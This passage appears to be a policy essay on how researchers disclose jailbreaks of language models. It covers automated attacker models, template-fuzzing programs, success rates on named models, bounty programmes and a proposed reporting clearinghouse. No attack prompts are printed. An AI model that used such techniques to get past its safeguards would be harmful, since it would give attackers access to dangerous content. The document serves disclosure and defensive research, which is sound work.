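In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested three leading models with an automated attacker that had up to ten rounds per conversation. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three on the first message. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the successful prompts because their exact wording could help attackers, but offered them to other researchers on request. The paper names only the general kinds of framing that worked. Owiredu-Ashley notified none of the developers before publishing, because these framings were already well known and revealed no new technical weakness.

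Withholding the exact prompts from publication is hard to reconcile with not sending them to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If the prompts could help attackers, they could also help these developers, who may know about a class of jailbreak without knowing which versions still work on their newest models.

Owiredu-Ashley also announced the release of the attacking model, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to write jailbreaks. It could stay useful for longer than any of the withheld prompts, which are the part of the work most likely to go out of date. The added danger is probably small, because Panfilov and colleagues had already shown that removing an attacker model's refusals is easy, and in early tests this model tended to drift from its task in long conversations and start complimenting its target.

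*TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, built at Amazon, that repeatedly alters jailbreak templates, which are reusable texts that an attacker can combine with any harmful request. On GPT-4o, the program succeeded on 98 per cent of 200 requests, compared with 28 per cent for the earlier program it was based on. Goel and colleagues published the full method but restricted the finished templates to verified researchers. They argued that a determined attacker could develop something similar anyway, because the method was fairly simple and built on published work. Withholding the templates therefore does little to stop a competent programmer, though it may stop people who could only have copied them.

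Goel and colleagues also showed how a developer can use working attack prompts. They collected 1,171 successful attacks on Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model from Google, and fine-tuned the model to give a safe answer to each. A new search for attacks then succeeded on 26 per cent of requests, down from 100 per cent, and needed 11 times as many queries per success. The tests reused harmful requests from the training examples, so the model may partly have learned to refuse those requests.

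Some researchers release everything. According to Maple and colleagues, JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, requires contributors to publish their attack materials so that others can reproduce the results. But a developer can train a model on the published prompts and raise its benchmark score without making it much more robust.

A researcher at MATS, an AI safety research organisation, was more cautious with a universal jailbreak found by accident in 2025. The researcher had built a program to generate realistic examples of AI agents misbehaving, to help train monitoring systems, and noticed that its prompt could be turned into a jailbreak. Adapting the prompt took two or three hours for one model, and within about three more days the researcher had confirmed that the jailbreak worked on three of four leading models.

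The researcher reported the prompt to developers where possible, and later published a description that left the prompt out. The public version names some of the general techniques involved but doesn't explain how the prompt combines them. It reports how much each part of the prompt contributed, but identifies the parts only by number. Developers and government AI institutes can ask for a fuller private report. The researcher still worried that an attacker might reconstruct the prompt, and that success rates for named models would show attackers where to start.

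Every technique in this jailbreak was already public, but the combination still worked on models that had presumably been trained against many of them. This weakens the argument that publishing a jailbreak is safe if its parts are already known. The secrecy may also have gained little time, because another jailbreaker independently published a prompt based on a similar idea.

### A written policy for benchmarks

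Most of these researchers made their own rules. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark described earlier, wrote a policy and consulted outside experts before publishing its results in 2026. Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. For each type of harm, they asked how severe and widespread it could be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether attackers mainly lack information or physical resources. The last question matters because a jailbreak that supplies information helps an attacker who lacks knowledge more than one who lacks a laboratory.

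MLCommons published its scoring rules, its evaluator's error rates and an overall result for each model. It withheld the attack prompts, the code and the identity of the attacks, which keeps developers from training their models on the test. Authorised auditors can inspect the withheld material, and one member organisation has already reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks.

MLCommons also declined to publish each model's results for each type of harm, mainly because its automatic evaluator made too many errors for it to give reliable margins of error. A member organisation had argued that results this sensitive shouldn't appear without them. Attackers could also have used the results to choose a model for a particular purpose. MLCommons plans to publish more of these results once its measurements improve, though probably not for weapons capable of mass harm.

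The MLCommons policy's criteria include whether a weakness transfers between models and whether someone can patch it. Both are good predictors of how long a technique will keep working. Another criterion, "potential downstream consequences", might cover greater harm on a more capable successor, but MLCommons doesn't say so explicitly.

### Do more jailbreak papers teach anything?

In 2025 Javier Rando argued in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* that most new attack papers are no longer worth writing. Early papers showed that rewording a request could defeat refusal training, and some later ones found new ways to attack models automatically. Since then, according to Rando, academics have mostly competed for slightly higher success rates against well-known weaknesses. He notes as evidence that researchers still test models with GCG, an early automated attack, rather than with its many slightly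 improved versions.

Rando compares this with research on buffer overflows, programming errors that let an attacker overwrite parts of a computer's memory. After an influential early paper explained how to exploit these errors, the important later work found fundamentally different ways to exploit them or defended against them, and security researchers didn't write hundreds more papers about minor variations. Rando wants jailbreak researchers to do the same, for example by breaking a defence that people believe is robust.

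The harm from publishing also strengthens the case for Rando's view. A paper that makes a known attack 5 per cent more effective gives attackers a better tool, but developers learn almost nothing new about the weakness from it.

Some colleagues replied that it is hard to predict which research will matter, and that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepted the second point but would prefer those people to work on more promising problems.

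Testing old techniques on a new model can provide new information about it. In July 2026, FAR.AI found that recombined old techniques still worked on two of four flagship models, which developers and governments needed to know. But researchers can often learn this by rerunning existing attacks, without publishing stronger ones.

The Amazon program is a harder case. By Rando's standard it mostly improves an existing attack, but the improvement was large. Anyone who had relied on the earlier program's 28 per cent would have greatly overestimated GPT-4o's resistance. That can make such an improvement worth reporting, even if the full method doesn't have to be public.

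### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, an experienced red-teamer, and Gleave reviewed the ways to report a jailbreak to the leading US developers. They found concrete routes only at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Channel | Who can report | Can the researcher talk about it? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | No, the agreement covers all findings | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
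| Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Paid |
| Anthropic's channel for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | None |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Their formal programmes exclude jailbreaks | No agreed terms | None |

A bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. Anthropic has run an invitation-only programme since May 2025 to test its classifiers. It also accepts reports from people who have seen universal jailbreaks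 for biological weapons posted on public forums.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements protect developers' reputations more than the public. In ordinary computer security, researchers usually waited a few months before publishing and could warn other affected companies in the meantime. Anthropic aims to share details of the flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days for the most serious and 45 days for the rest, unless there is a compelling security reason to wait, but its jailbreak bounty has no such time limit.

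The argument for keeping quiet about a fixed jailbreak is stronger than their criticism suggests, because the jailbreak may still work on the model's successor or on another company's model. But that is also a reason to tell the other company, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found it unclear whether the agreements allow this.

Anthropic's channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with hacking is much more open. The company launched it on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, when Fable 5 returned after the US government's export controls. Researchers don't need to sign a non-disclosure agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic opened a channel like this for hacking but not for biological weapons, since the risk from biological weapons is no less severe.

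Anthropic's main bounty policy from May 2026 excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address where people outside the bounty programmes can report them. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy, but it is unclear whether this protects people who test jailbreaks, since jailbreaks are out of scope. This uncertainty may deter a researcher from reporting that they made a model produce weapons instructions, which breaches its terms of use.

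At the other developers, a report may go unanswered. Google offers feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside its products, but neither suits a detailed report of a universal jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Newer Grok models resist the MATS researcher's jailbreak much better than Grok 4 did. SpaceXAI may act on reports without answering them, or may have improved its safeguards for other reasons.

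### Why developers are wary of open channels

Developers have some good reasons for restricting these channels. An agreement reduces the risk that someone publishes a jailbreak before the developer can fix it. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing model behaviour takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, since a classifier can block an attack quickly while the weakness remains in the model. Developers have no reason to avoid hearing about a problem just because a full repair may take a long time.

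An open channel can also attract more reports than anyone can read. Garland (2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*) says large technology companies are receiving so many poorly researched, AI-generated reports of software flaws that valid ones are harder to find. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a similar increase, according to Hale (2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Jailbreak reports could be even harder to sort, because the developer has to judge both whether the prompt works and whether each answer is dangerous. Screening applicants keeps the number of reports manageable but excludes anyone who finds a serious jailbreak by chance.

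Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of legal liability is also a reason. A written report proves that the developer knew about a danger, which could help someone who later sues for negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this fear explains any particular case of silence.

The developers' programmes have changed little since August. In November OpenAI raised the top payment in its bug bounty to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three times what it offered in July for a universal biology jailbreak. Higher rewards give researchers more reason to report a finding to the developer rather than sell it to criminals, but they don't help other companies learn about it.

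### Sharing across developers and successors

Reporting a jailbreak to every affected developer matters because attackers can switch models. Suppose the same jailbreak works on three equally capable models, and each developer needs a week to fix it. If all three developers learn about it on the same day, it stops working on all three models after a week, but if the researcher is allowed to tell only one, attackers can switch to another model that is just as capable.

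Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* accepts that developers should tell one another about significant risks, to make current and future models safer. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged for them to share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one company reaches the others.

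Retesting on successor models matters because a fix may not carry over, and resistance doesn't improve consistently across developers. The MATS researcher reran one jailbreak on 23 models from seven developers. It succeeded on all 179 harmful requests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on none with several newer Claude models. With reasoning switched off, success fell from over 99 per cent on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to about 20 per cent on Kimi K3, while all the DeepSeek models tested still complied almost every time.

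OpenAI tests some new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, but none of the reporting programmes appears to guarantee this for every finding. OpenAI's biology bounty gives researchers an incentive to retest. When the programme moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, anyone with an old jailbreak could try it on the new model and might earn $50,000 if it still worked. But researchers looking for a reward choose what to retest, and they may be least likely to retry jailbreaks that have already earned a payment.

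### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year and grade them on a common scale. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then give the developers a limited period to fix the weakness. The researcher who reported it could then take public credit and receive a payment funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received, how serious they were, and how long each fix took.

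The proposed clearinghouse is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws affecting several vendors since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that centre's existing process. The tool could be the start of a clearinghouse, but it is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

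Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish the scale they use to grade reports and to relax their non-disclosure agreements, which developers could do without waiting for a new organisation. Researchers would still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they could warn governments and other affected developers straight away, and describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period.

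A clearinghouse would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, making it a tempting target for hackers. It would also do little about fine-tuning attacks on open-weight models, because developers can't fix those models after release. Developers who ignore reports today might ignore the clearinghouse too, unless a government required them to take part.

The clearinghouse's collection of jailbreaks could also be its greatest advantage for judging which techniques carry over to new models. The proposed statistics would show how quickly developers fix a jailbreak, but not whether the fix lasts. If developers let the clearinghouse test each new model before release, it could rerun every jailbreak it holds and warn them about any that still work. It could also publish the share that still work, which would supply the missing data on jailbreaks' half-lives.
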